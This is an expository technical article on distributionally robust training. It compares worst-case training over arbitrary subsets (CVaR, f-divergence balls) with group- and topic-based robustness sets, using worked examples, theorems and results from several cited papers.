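# Choosing the Groups in Robust Training: Topics and Clusters versus Arbitrary Worst-Case Subsets

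## Distribution shift, subpopulations and worst-case training

Training a machine-learning model usually means finding the settings that give the lowest average loss over a collection of examples, where the loss is a number measuring how far a prediction misses. A model with a low average loss can still perform badly on part of the data, and its users may care about exactly that part. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods in which the modeller specifies a set of conditions that the model might meet in use and looks for the model that does best under the worst of them. The resulting model depends largely on which conditions are in the set. The modeller could include every sufficiently large subset of the examples, or only subsets that mean something to a person, such as the topics of a body of text.

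### Average-loss training and what it neglects

A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, given the words before it. Its loss on a word is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its perplexity is the exponential of its mean loss per word. Lower is better: at perplexity 32 the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing among 32 equally likely words. (Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary, since a model with fewer words to choose among has an easier job.)

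Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a model on Yelp reviews and measured a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When they trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire sentences, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. This means the loss per word rose from about 3.47 to 3.76, and the typical probability of the correct word fell by about a quarter. The mixture contained as many reviews as before, so adding the news data made the model worse at reviews.

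Average-loss training explains this easily enough. It chooses the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E_train[ℓ(x; θ)],

where ℓ(x; θ) is the loss on example x and E_train is the average over the training distribution. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or, for language models, maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). In a mixture with 90% news, cutting the news loss by 0.1 lowers the overall average by 0.09, while the same cut on reviews lowers it by 0.01. Reviews have to improve nine times as much to count the same.

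A model with room for everything could improve on both. The conflict appears when something is scarce, such as the model's capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and counted how many facts a model could reproduce after training. A model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing when the biographies made up a quarter of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training hardly helped, since at a 20% share the model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. They compare this to a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited capacity leaves out rare material until it is common enough to be worth the space. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, use a similar idea,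 "capacity competition", to predict how the loss on each domain depends on the proportions of all the others.

Training time is also limited. Oren and colleagues gave their models the same number of training batches, so a model trained on 90% news also made fewer passes over the reviews. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects for languages instead of topics, using models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. With the total held at 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the smaller model's loss on other languages began to rise once English took up more than about 40%. With 90 billion tokens of other languages held fixed and English added on top, loss on those languages hardly changed, even when English reached 60% of the data. Added text therefore does not always do harm, and the jump from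 32 to 43 is probably partly due to small models and a fixed amount of training. The trade-off remains when model capacity or training time is limited.

### Subpopulation shift

Training on a mixture and testing on reviews alone is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Nobody can prepare for every such difference, so Oren and colleagues considered only subpopulation shift, in which the test distribution is one part of the training distribution or a new mixture of its parts. *ProME* (2026) describes the same shift in terms of groups, whose proportions change at deployment while the distribution within each group stays fixed. The test reviews can all be new, since only the distributions have to overlap.

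The restriction is reasonable for large text collections, because people gather text from many sources in the hope of covering whatever comes up later. But it excludes some shifts that the term covers elsewhere. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of image benchmarks, applies the term to test subpopulations that are absent from the training data, and so from any new mixture of it, such as dog breeds that the model has never seen under the label "dog".

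If the modeller knows the target in advance, simpler remedies are available, such as further training on reviews, but each target then needs its own model. DRO is for cases where a single model must be used and nobody knows which part of the data it will be applied to.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

Let 𝒫 be the robustness set, the collection of test distributions against which the modeller wants protection (many papers write "uncertainty set"). DRO solves

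min over θ of sup over p in 𝒫 of E_p[ℓ(x; θ)].

The supremum, "sup", is the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set can produce, or the limit that such losses approach. The formula does not require knowing the true test distribution p_test. If p_test lies in 𝒫, its expected loss cannot exceed the supremum, so lowering the supremum lowers an upper bound on the test loss. This bound does not apply if p_test lies outside 𝒫.

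The choice of robustness set can change which model DRO picks, as an invented example shows. Model A has a loss of 2 on news and 6 on reviews, and model B has a loss of 3 on news and 4 on reviews. On training data that is 90% news and 10% reviews, A averages 2.4 and B averages 3.1, so average-loss training picks A. If the robustness set contains all mixtures of news and reviews, the worst case for both models is pure reviews, and DRO picks B because its loss there is 4 rather than 6. If the set contains only mixtures with at most 20% reviews, the worst-case losses are 2.8 for A and 3.2 for B, so DRO picks A.

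Guarding against distributions that never occur can raise the loss on those that do. Suppose, in the same example, that the modeller used the large set, got B, and then met test data with 20% reviews. B's loss is 3.2, which is within the guaranteed ceiling of 4, but A's would have been 2.8. B is the better model only when reviews make up more than a third of the test data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) acknowledge in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, away from the worst case, nothing in the formulation ensures that the robust model beats the ordinary one.

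### Reweighting data is different from altering inputs

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the minimum and supremum as a game. An adversary weights the training examples to make the average loss as high as possible, and the learner then minimises the reweighted loss.

"Adversary" has a different meaning in the literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. In the standard version, which *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) discusses alongside distribution shift, the attacker replaces an input x with x + δ, where the size of δ is limited and the correct answer stays the same. Reweighting does not change x. It can raise a subset's share of the reviews from 10% to 100%, but it cannot add a misspelling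 to a review or produce a sentence that had zero probability under the training distribution.

The general DRO framework covers both, which adds to the confusion. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) defends against altered inputs by taking the worst case over a Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions within a given distance of the training distribution. The distance depends on how far the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Distributions in the ball can include inputs that the training distribution lacks, whereas the robustness sets for topics and subsets contain only reweightings of the training distribution.

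### Conditional value at risk

Which reweightings should count? The least committal answer limits only their size. Fix a level α between 0 and 1 and admit every distribution p with

αp(x) ≤ p_train(x) for all x.

Under any distribution p in this set, no example is more than 1/α times as likely as under the training distribution p_train. Equivalently, p_train is a mixture that contains p with weight α. The highest expected loss over the set is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the mean loss on the worst α fraction of the training distribution. DRO with this set is example-level robustness, since the worst case may be any sufficiently large subset of individual examples.

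In the Yelp mixture, reviews are a tenth of the data. At α = 0.1, a test distribution made up entirely of reviews is just inside the set. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the share of reviews at most fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so the guarantee does not cover a test distribution of only reviews. Choosing α therefore amounts to guessing the size of the smallest subpopulation that matters.

The measure comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed it as a target for reducing the risk of a portfolio, and the form that makes it practical for training is usually credited to that work:

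CVaR at level α = min over η of { E_train[(ℓ − η)₊]/α + η }.

In this dual form, η is a real-valued threshold, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. The two forms agree for the following reason. For any admissible p and any η, a loss is never larger than η + (ℓ − η)₊, so E_p[ℓ] is at most η + E_p[(ℓ − η)₊]. Because p is nowhere more than 1/α times p_train, that is at most η + E_train[(ℓ − η)₊]/α. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, and the smallest of these bounds equals it.

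The two forms give the same value in a small example. Suppose a model's losses on ten equally likely examples are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 11, with a mean of 4, and let α = 0.3. In the first form, each example has probability 0.1 in training, and the adversary can raise it to at most 0.1/0.3, or one third. The adversary puts a third on each of the three largest losses, which gives (5 + 8 + 11)/3 = 8. In the dual form with η = 4, the excesses are 1, 4 and 7, their average over all ten examples is 1.2, and 1.2/0.3 + 4 = 8. Setting η to 3 gives about 8.33 and setting it to 8 gives 9, both too high. Any η from 4 to 5 gives 8, because it separates the three largest losses from the other seven.

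The level moves the result between two familiar extremes:

| Level α | Highest probability for one example | CVaR of the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.0 (the ordinary mean) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11.0 (the single worst loss) |

At α = 0.25 the worst quarter is two and a half examples, so the two largest losses get probability 0.4 each and the third gets the remaining 0.2. Some papers label the level by 1 − α instead. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026), for example, calls the mean of the worst 30% CVaR at level 0.7.

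The dual form replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, which training can adjust along with θ. It also shows that in CVaR training, examples with losses below the threshold contribute nothing to the update, while those above it count 1/α times as much as usual.

### Group DRO

The alternative is to draw up a list of groups before training and admit only mixtures of those. With P_g for the distribution of examples in group g, group DRO solves

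min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(x; θ)].

The set contains every mixture of the groups, but the formula needs only the single groups because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest. The worst mixture therefore puts all its weight on the worst group, however small that group is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. An ordinary model classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. Their method requires group labels for the training images but not for the test images.

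If the ten losses from earlier fall into two topics of five examples, one with losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11 and the other with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the topic means are 4.2 and 3.8. Group DRO would minimize the larger mean, 4.2. CVaR at level 0.5 also averages five of the ten losses, but they can be any five, so its value is the mean of the five largest, 6.2. There are 252 ways to pick five examples from ten, and the grouping allows only two of them. If one topic contained the five hardest examples, both methods would give 6.2.

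Under CVaR, the worst case is whichever examples have the highest losses during training. Any example is eligible, including a garbled sentence that no user will ever write, which is why Oren and colleagues thought the method too conservative for text. Under group DRO, a person or a clustering program defines the groups beforehand, and training can only choose among them. A model can therefore do well on every group and still do badly on a subset that cuts across them.

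## Why protecting every possible subset is too conservative

The main attraction of example-level robustness is that it needs no list of groups. The CVaR at level α is an upper bound on the average loss of every group containing at least a fraction α of the training distribution, including groups nobody has thought of. But this bound can be far above the groups' actual losses. In classification, the worst case over all subsets can rank models exactly as the average error does, in which case minimising it gives no extra protection. In addition, many of the hardest examples in real data are errors, and concentrating on them makes the model worse.

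### Worst-case error rises and falls with average error

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier has error rate R on the training distribution. Under CVaR at level α, the adversary can make any example up to 1/α times as likely. Every mistake costs the same, so the adversary does best by putting as much weight as possible on the mistakes, whichever they are. That raises their total probability from R to R/α, or to 1 if R/α is larger than 1:

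worst-case error = min(1, R/α).

The formula depends on how many mistakes there are, but not on where they are. Take five equally common topics, α = 0.2, and three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Error on each topic | Average error | Worst subset at α = 0.2 | Worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on all five | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% on one, 0% on four | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 45% on one, 0% on four | 9% | 45% | 45% |

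A and B score equally badly on example-level robustness, although B is useless on one topic and A is acceptable on all of them. For B, the worst subset can be the topic on which it fails. For A, the adversary has to combine the mistakes from all five topics with an equal number of correct answers, and no topic resembles that subset. Example-level robustness even ranks C above A, as average error does, because C makes slightly fewer mistakes, even though they are all in one topic.

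Hu and colleagues proved the general version for f-divergence balls, a broad family of robustness sets. Let r be the factor by which the adversary multiplies an example's probability. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) over the training distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ball contains every distribution whose divergence from the training distribution is at most some radius. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)²/2 gives a version of the chi-square divergence.

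R_adv denotes the worst-case error over such a ball. By Theorem 1, a classifier with R_adv below 1 has a lower R_adv than another classifier exactly when its ordinary error is lower. If a classifier has R_adv equal to 1, so does every classifier with the same or higher ordinary error. The theorem holds for any kind of model, on a finite sample as well as on the full distribution.

The proof first shows that the adversary needs only two multipliers, one for mistakes and one for correct answers. Averaging the multipliers within each group keeps the total weight on mistakes the same and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The worst-case error is then R times the multiplier on mistakes, and that multiplier depends on the classifier only through R. The remaining steps show that this product increases with R until it reaches 1.

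A modeller who trains several classifiers and picks the one with the lowest worst-case error rate will also be picking the one with the lowest average error rate, so the worst-case calculation is unnecessary for this choice.

### Smooth training losses

Neural networks are trained on a smoother substitute for the 0-1 loss, which jumps between two values and gives the optimiser no direction in which to improve. Substitutes include the logistic loss and cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Theorem 1 does not cover these losses, because they depend on how large a mistake is, but the other two theorems do.

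Theorem 2 considers an idealised case in which the learner knows the training distribution and may use any function as its classifier. It assumes that f is differentiable and that the loss treats the classes symmetrically and is classification-calibrated. Calibration means that minimising the average loss over all functions produces the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class for every input. Logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses all qualify. Under these conditions, every solution of the worst-case problem agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input the adversary gives weight to, and at least one solution agrees with it everywhere. Average-loss training also aims for the Bayes classifier.

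The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that at some input the robust classifier ranks class B first although class A is more probable in training. The classifier follows the reweighted probabilities, so the adversary must have given B a larger multiplier than A. But a classifier that ranks B first has a higher loss when the answer is A, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by shifting a little weight from B to A. This shift would bring the two multipliers closer together and so would not increase the divergence, which means the original weights cannot have been the worst ones.

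Theorem 3 drops the idealisation and applies to a finite sample and any model that gradient methods can train, if the loss is differentiable and the prediction is a single number. Hu and colleagues call one loss steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope times a factor that grows with the loss. They show that any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of average-loss training with some steeper loss. (For linear models with a convex loss, this point is the global optimum of both problems.) The dual form of CVaR shows this, because with the threshold η fixed at its final value, the objective is the average of (ℓ − η)₊/α plus a constant. Robust training therefore replaces one substitute for the error rate with another that is more sensitive to outliers.

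The new loss still leads to the Bayes classifier only under the further condition that examples on which the model is undecided still count. This condition always holds for Kullback–Leibler balls but can fail for CVaR. An undecided prediction has a logistic loss of about 0.69, and η rises above that once the classifier gets more than a fraction α of the examples wrong. By then the worst-case error rate is already 1.

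These results are only limited evidence against protecting every subset. Theorem 2 assumes a model with unlimited capacity, which has little need for robust training because it can do as well as possible on every group at once if the input shows which group an example belongs to. Groups conflict when the model or its training is limited, and a steeper loss then does lead to a different classifier. Theorem 3 leaves open whether that classifier is better or worse on any particular group. The experiments on photographs below show that it can be better, but nothing in the objective directs training towards groups.

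Hu and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the mismatch between training loss and error rate, and partly on the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They therefore propose tying the weights together within user-defined groups.

### Log loss in language modelling

Users judge a language model by its perplexity, which is computed from the same log loss the model trains on. There is therefore no mismatch between the two, and the exact collapse in Theorem 1 does not occur. The ten losses in the earlier CVaR example had a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 8 at level 0.3. A model with a loss of 4 on every example has the same mean but a CVaR of 4, so the two objectives are not equivalent. Hu and colleagues make the corresponding point about regression, where training and testing also use the same loss. A steeper loss may make a regression model truly more robust, but it also makes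 the model extremely sensitive to outliers.

Next-word prediction is still a choice among classes, so Theorem 2 bears on which word is ranked first, but it does not fix the probabilities, which can change a lot. Suppose one word follows a context 90% of the time and another follows it 10% of the time, and each occurrence counts as one example. Average-loss training gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At α = 0.25, the adversary can make the rarer word four times as common, and the best defence is to predict 0.6 and 0.4. The ranking is unchanged, but the perplexity for this choice on ordinary text rises from 1.38 to 1.74. At α = 0.2, the best defence is to give each word a probability of 0.5.

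The model in this example had the true probabilities, but protecting every subset moved its predictions away from them to guard against the less likely word repeatedly turning up in the same context. A change of topic can make some contexts more common than others, and it can change which word is likely if the context does not show the topic. But an adversary that picks individual occurrences can change the odds in every context and topic at once. Protecting every subset therefore makes a language model less accurate on ordinary text in order to protect against shifts that are hard to imagine occurring.

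### How much data the guarantee needs

By Theorem 1, a classifier trained in the ordinary way has the lowest worst-case error available, but that error may be high. The worst case amplifies the ordinary error and any uncertainty about it. Under CVaR the amplification factor is 1/α, so to get the worst-case error down to 1% at α = 0.2, the ordinary error has to be 0.2%.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, worked out the cost for a family of f-divergences with an order k greater than 1, where k = 2 is the chi-square case. For a chi-square ball of radius ρ, they give the worst-case error in closed form:

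worst-case error = R + √(2ρR(1 − R)) if R is below 1/(1 + 2ρ), and 1 otherwise.

The smallest chi-square ball that contains every subset with at least a fifth of the data has ρ = 2. It also contains many other distributions, and they make a large difference when mistakes are rare:

| Ordinary error | Worst case, CVaR at α = 0.2 | Worst case, chi-square at ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 70% |
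| 1% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.4% |

Getting the chi-square figure down to 1% would take an ordinary error of about one in 40,000.

The number of training examples needed grows accordingly. Let d be the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, and suppose that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. Ordinary learning then needs on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error of ε, while reaching a worst-case error of ε over a chi-square ball takes on the order of (d/ε)(1 + ρ/ε). With ρ = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is about 200 times as many, ignoring constant factors. If no classifier in the class is perfect, ordinary learning already needs on the order of d/ε² examples, and the chi-square ball multiplies that only by about 1 + ρ. Orders below 2 require more examples, and at k = 1.5 the number grows like 1/ε³ whether or not the class contains a perfect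 classifier.

For the chi-square ball when no classifier is perfect, earlier work had left a gap between a lower bound of 1/ε² and an upper bound of 1/ε⁴. Aigner-Horev and colleagues closed it up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that minimising the ordinary number of mistakes achieves these rates, again up to logarithmic factors, so a learner gains almost nothing by using the robust objective. The Kullback–Leibler case remains open and looks worse. The worst-case error there shrinks only like ρ/log(1/R) when the ordinary error R is small, so halving the worst-case error means roughly squaring R, for instance from one in a thousand to one in a million.

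All these rates are for the 0-1 loss and the least favourable data distribution. They do not apply directly to a language model's log loss.

### The hardest examples are often errors

So far we have assumed that the data are correct. In practice some labels are wrong and some inputs are garbage. A model that has learned the real pattern will have a high loss on those examples, so CVaR training gives them the largest weight it can.

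In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters, starting with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training examples. They trained a small neural network in three ways, with average loss, CVaR and chi-square DRO, and measured its accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups (white, other, male and female). Both robust methods did worse than average-loss training on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down from one pass over the data to the next. Their losses still fell steadily, so the problem was the choice of objective rather than a failure to minimise it.

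Zhai and colleagues then cleaned the training data. They trained a network with average loss, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this with a new network each time until they had removed 1,000 examples, about a fifth of the data. On the remaining 4,049, the robust methods became stable and performed well. When they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, average-loss training did slightly worse, while both robust methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

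The deletion experiment is suggestive, but it removes hard examples whether or not they are wrong, and the robust methods emphasise hard examples. Some of the thousand deleted examples may have been correct records of unusual defendants. The experiment with flipped labels provides better evidence, because the experimenters knew which examples were wrong.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) describes the conflict in general terms. Robust statistics, which deals with corrupted data, typically protects an estimate by limiting the influence of extreme points. CVaR does the opposite, in the sense that it puts weight only on the points with the highest losses. Unfortunately, both are called "robust", even though the weighting that makes a method robust to shifts in the test data can also make it fragile to errors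 in the training data.

### Trimming the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to throw away the very worst examples before looking for the worst subset. They assume that the observed training distribution is a mixture,

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃,

where P is the clean distribution, P̃ is an arbitrary distribution of outliers, and ε is less than one half. Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), considers every way of removing a fraction ε of the data, takes the one that leaves the lowest worst-case loss, and minimises that loss. For CVaR this amounts to

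min over η of { E[(ℓ − η)₊ | ℓ is not among the highest ε of losses]/α + η }.

During training, the method works on one batch at a time. It computes the losses, sorts them, drops the top fraction ε, finds the best η for the rest, and takes a gradient step. On photographs, Zhai and colleagues used batches of 400 with ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, so each step ignored the two photographs with the highest losses and trained on roughly the next 80.

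On the same ten losses, DORO with ε = 0.1 drops the largest, 11, which lowers the CVaR at level 0.3 from 8 to about 5.9. Dropping it is an improvement if the 11 came from a garbled sentence, but if it came from the only example of a rare topic, training no longer covers that topic.

Besides COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues used CelebA, in which a model must tell from photographs of faces whether the person has blond hair, and CivilComments, in which it must recognise toxic online comments. These have 162,770 and 269,038 training examples, and 16 overlapping groups each. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

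| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-square DRO with trimming | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons. The gain for CVaR on CelebA is the most striking because average accuracy also recovered by ten points. The other gains are smaller. They are one or two points on COMPAS, and the half-point gain for chi-square DRO on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Trimming also made training steadier. For CVaR on CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0, though average-loss training was much steadier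 still, at 0.7.

Plain CVaR still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 53.9% to 66.4%, despite the noise. This does not contradict Theorem 1, but it shows that the theorem's worst case has little to do with groups. Zhai and colleagues used α = 0.1. Average-loss training had an error rate of 5.0%, so the formula gives it a worst-case error of 50%. The CVaR model had an error rate of 17.2%, which gives a worst-case error of 100%. The CVaR model is therefore much worse by the example-level measure, even though its worst-group accuracy is higher. The steeper loss happened to favour the worst-performing group on CelebA, but it did not do so on CivilComments.

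The theory behind trimming is also weaker than the accuracy figures. Zhai and colleagues proved that a model which minimises the trimmed objective exactly will come close to the lowest CVaR attainable on clean data. If the mean squared loss is bounded, the gap shrinks like √ε, and in general no method that sees only the contaminated data can do better. But Li and colleagues point out that the batch procedure has no such guarantee, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that finding the minimiser for a neural network is generally difficult. Their ceiling on the loss of individual groups also includes the term

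(3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² bounds the mean squared loss. CelebA's smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training data. With α set to that share and ε = 0.005, the term is about 25σ. A group of that size cannot have an average loss above about 11σ anyway, so for blond men the ceiling is empty.

### Rare examples and wrong ones

The fraction of examples to trim, ε, has to be guessed. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell as ε increased, peaking at 0.005, which Zhai and colleagues conjecture is about the true share of errors in the dataset. For COMPAS they used ε = 0.2, which means ignoring the hardest fifth of every batch. Half a per cent of CelebA is about 814 photographs, and only 1,387 show blond men. If those had been the hardest examples, trimming could have removed more than half of them. The results suggest that it did not remove that many, but an algorithm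 that uses only losses cannot distinguish a mislabelled photograph from an unusual one.

More recent work has extended trimming without removing this ambiguity. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies it to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The usual survival loss compares each patient with others still at risk, so it does not split into a sum over examples and DORO does not apply directly. The paper's method uses gradient steps to adjust two sets of weights, one to reduce the influence of suspected outliers and one to emphasise the worst subset of the remaining data. For ordinary losses, which are sums over examples, the method reduces to CVaR with trimming.

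In a simulation, Kim and colleagues mixed 90% of one group, 8% of another and 2% outliers. They scored the models by the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, where random ordering scores 0.5. The standard model was stable but scored about 0.55 on its worse group. Robust training fluctuated wildly without trimming, but settled near 0.70 with trimming at ε = 0.05. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, linear models scored 0.501 with a standard method, 0.574 with chi-square DRO and 0.613 with the new method. On FLC, another survival benchmark, they scored 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, with standard deviations of almost 0.04, so the differences may well be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also created the outliers in the real data, by inverting the predicted risks of the 2% of training patients at highest risk. This makes the comparison clean, but trimming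 should catch errors of this kind.

Li and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for a different kind of shift. They let an adversary inspect the training data and replace any fraction ε of it with arbitrary points, and they gave an efficient algorithm whose error in the worst-case objective is of order √ε. The result covers Wasserstein balls, which model shift by moving data points instead of reweighting them, and models that are linear apart from a final convex loss. For these, the worst-case problem reduces to ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters, so the algorithm doesn't have to pick out the highest losses. Li and colleagues warn that sets like CVaR's could be counterproductive when the training data are corrupted. Their theorem leaves the noise problem unsolved for subpopulations and for neural networks.

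### Group labels come back in the tuning

Example-level robustness is supposed to work without group labels, and the training runs of Zhai and colleagues did not use any. The choice of model did. They saved a copy of the network after every epoch (more often on CivilComments) and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, for which they had group labels. They also chose α and ε by worst-group accuracy. Without the labels, the picture on CelebA changes completely. These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, of the networks that different selection rules picked:

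| Training method | Highest worst-group accuracy (needs labels) | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR with trimming, α = 0.2 | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| Chi-square DRO, α = 0.2 | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| Chi-square DRO with trimming, α = 0.2 | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Average-loss training does best under both selection rules that don't use labels, although its lead over trimmed CVaR is negligible under the average-accuracy rule. Selecting by trimmed CVaR doesn't change the order of the top methods. The table also shows that plain CVaR is sensitive to α. It reached 66.4% at α = 0.1 but only 49.9% at α = 0.2, which is below average-loss training, even when labels were used to pick the epoch.

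In theory, α should equal the smallest important group's share of the data, which in CelebA is 0.0085, for blond men. The values that worked best were between 0.1 and 0.25, more than ten times as large. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise blond men's share of the data only from 0.85% to 8.5%, so the formal guarantee does not cover a test set made up entirely of blond men. Setting α to 0.0085 would have meant training on the three or four hardest photographs in each batch of 400, and with even a small rate of labelling errors, a good part of those would be mislabelled. Label noise therefore requires an α too large for the guarantee to cover the groups it was meant to protect.

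Zhai and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if nothing is known about the groups, then for any selection rule, the groups can be drawn so that the rule does no better than picking the highest average accuracy. They conclude that a rule can be provably better only if it uses prior knowledge or assumptions about the groups. Other researchers have tried assumptions weaker than a list of groups, such as requiring the adversary's weights to vary smoothly between similar examples.

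Selection without group labels can sometimes work. Kim and colleagues chose their settings by the loss on the hardest 5% or 10% of the validation data and still improved the worst group on METABRIC. This does not contradict the theorem, because the C-index is not an error rate and the theorem guarantees only that some grouping defeats the rule. The rule can still succeed when the groups coincide with the hard cases, as the clinical groups in METABRIC may have.

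## What changes when the subsets are defined by topics

Under example-level robustness, the adversary can weight each sentence separately, so it can build its worst case out of garbled text and unlucky wording. When the subsets are defined by topic, it can only make whole topics more or less common. Within each topic, it must keep easy and hard sentences in the proportions found in the training data.

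### The topic robustness set

Oren and colleagues assume that every sentence x belongs to a topic z, which the language model is not told. Producing a sentence then takes two steps: draw a topic from p_train(z), and draw a sentence from that topic's own distribution p(x | z). At test time the topic proportions may change to any p(z) with

αp(z) ≤ p_train(z) for every topic z,

while p(x | z) stays the same. This is the CVaR condition with topics in place of examples, so no topic can become more than 1/α times as common as it was in training. DRO with this topic robustness set solves

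min over θ of sup over p(z) in the set of Σ_z p(z) L(z; θ),

where L(z; θ) is the model's mean loss on topic z. (Topic CVaR, the full method, also subtracts each topic's difficulty from its loss. The calculations in this section use plain losses.)

If α is no larger than the smallest topic's share of the data, the adversary can choose any mixture of topics, including a single one, and the objective is the same as in group DRO. A larger α rules out some of these mixtures, such as the smallest topic alone.

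Hu and colleagues had proposed the same structure for classification a year earlier, to keep worst-case training from collapsing into ordinary training. They call the groups latent categories, and they credit Storkey and Sugiyama (2007) with the assumption that only the proportions of the categories change. They limit the f-divergence between the new proportions and the old ones instead of capping each proportion. They leave the choice of categories to the user, who is supposed to know what might shift. Their suggestions include class labels, finer sub-categories (influenza types A, B and C under the label "flu"), and the time or place of data collection.

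A toy example from Oren and colleagues shows the effect of giving all sentences in a topic the same weight. The training distribution contains six possible sentences, four from news and two from reviews, and one of the six is ungrammatical and extremely rare. With a low enough α, example-level robustness gives all six the same probability, including the ungrammatical one. With topics, the adversary can raise the share of reviews or of news but cannot single out a sentence, so the ungrammatical one stays as rare within its topic as before.

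### The topic set lies inside the example-level set

At the same α, the example-level set contains every test distribution in the topic set. Under topic proportions p(z), sentence x has probability Σ_z p(z)p(x | z). Each p(z) is at most p_train(z)/α, so this sum is at most Σ_z p_train(z)p(x | z)/α = p_train(x)/α, which is the example-level limit. The converse is false, because a collection of unusually hard sentences from one topic can satisfy the example-level condition without being a mixture of whole topics.

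For any given model, the topic worst-case loss is never higher than the example-level worst-case loss, because the adversary has fewer options. For the same reason, the guarantee covers fewer test distributions. A lower worst-case loss is therefore not an improvement in itself, and the topic set is the better choice only if the model is unlikely to be tested on the distributions that set leaves out.

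The argument applies beyond topics. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let the distribution of the inputs shift while the distribution of the answer given the input stays fixed. The worst case over inputs and answers together is an upper bound on the worst case over inputs alone, and they consider it often too conservative. They attribute the gap to subpopulations with a high observed loss, which may be due to random noise, rather than a high expected loss. In a toy regression problem, they fitted a line through the origin to data on both sides of zero. Ordinary training greatly underestimated the worst-case loss, and the example-level objective overestimated it. Only their input-level objective selected a line that fitted both sides.

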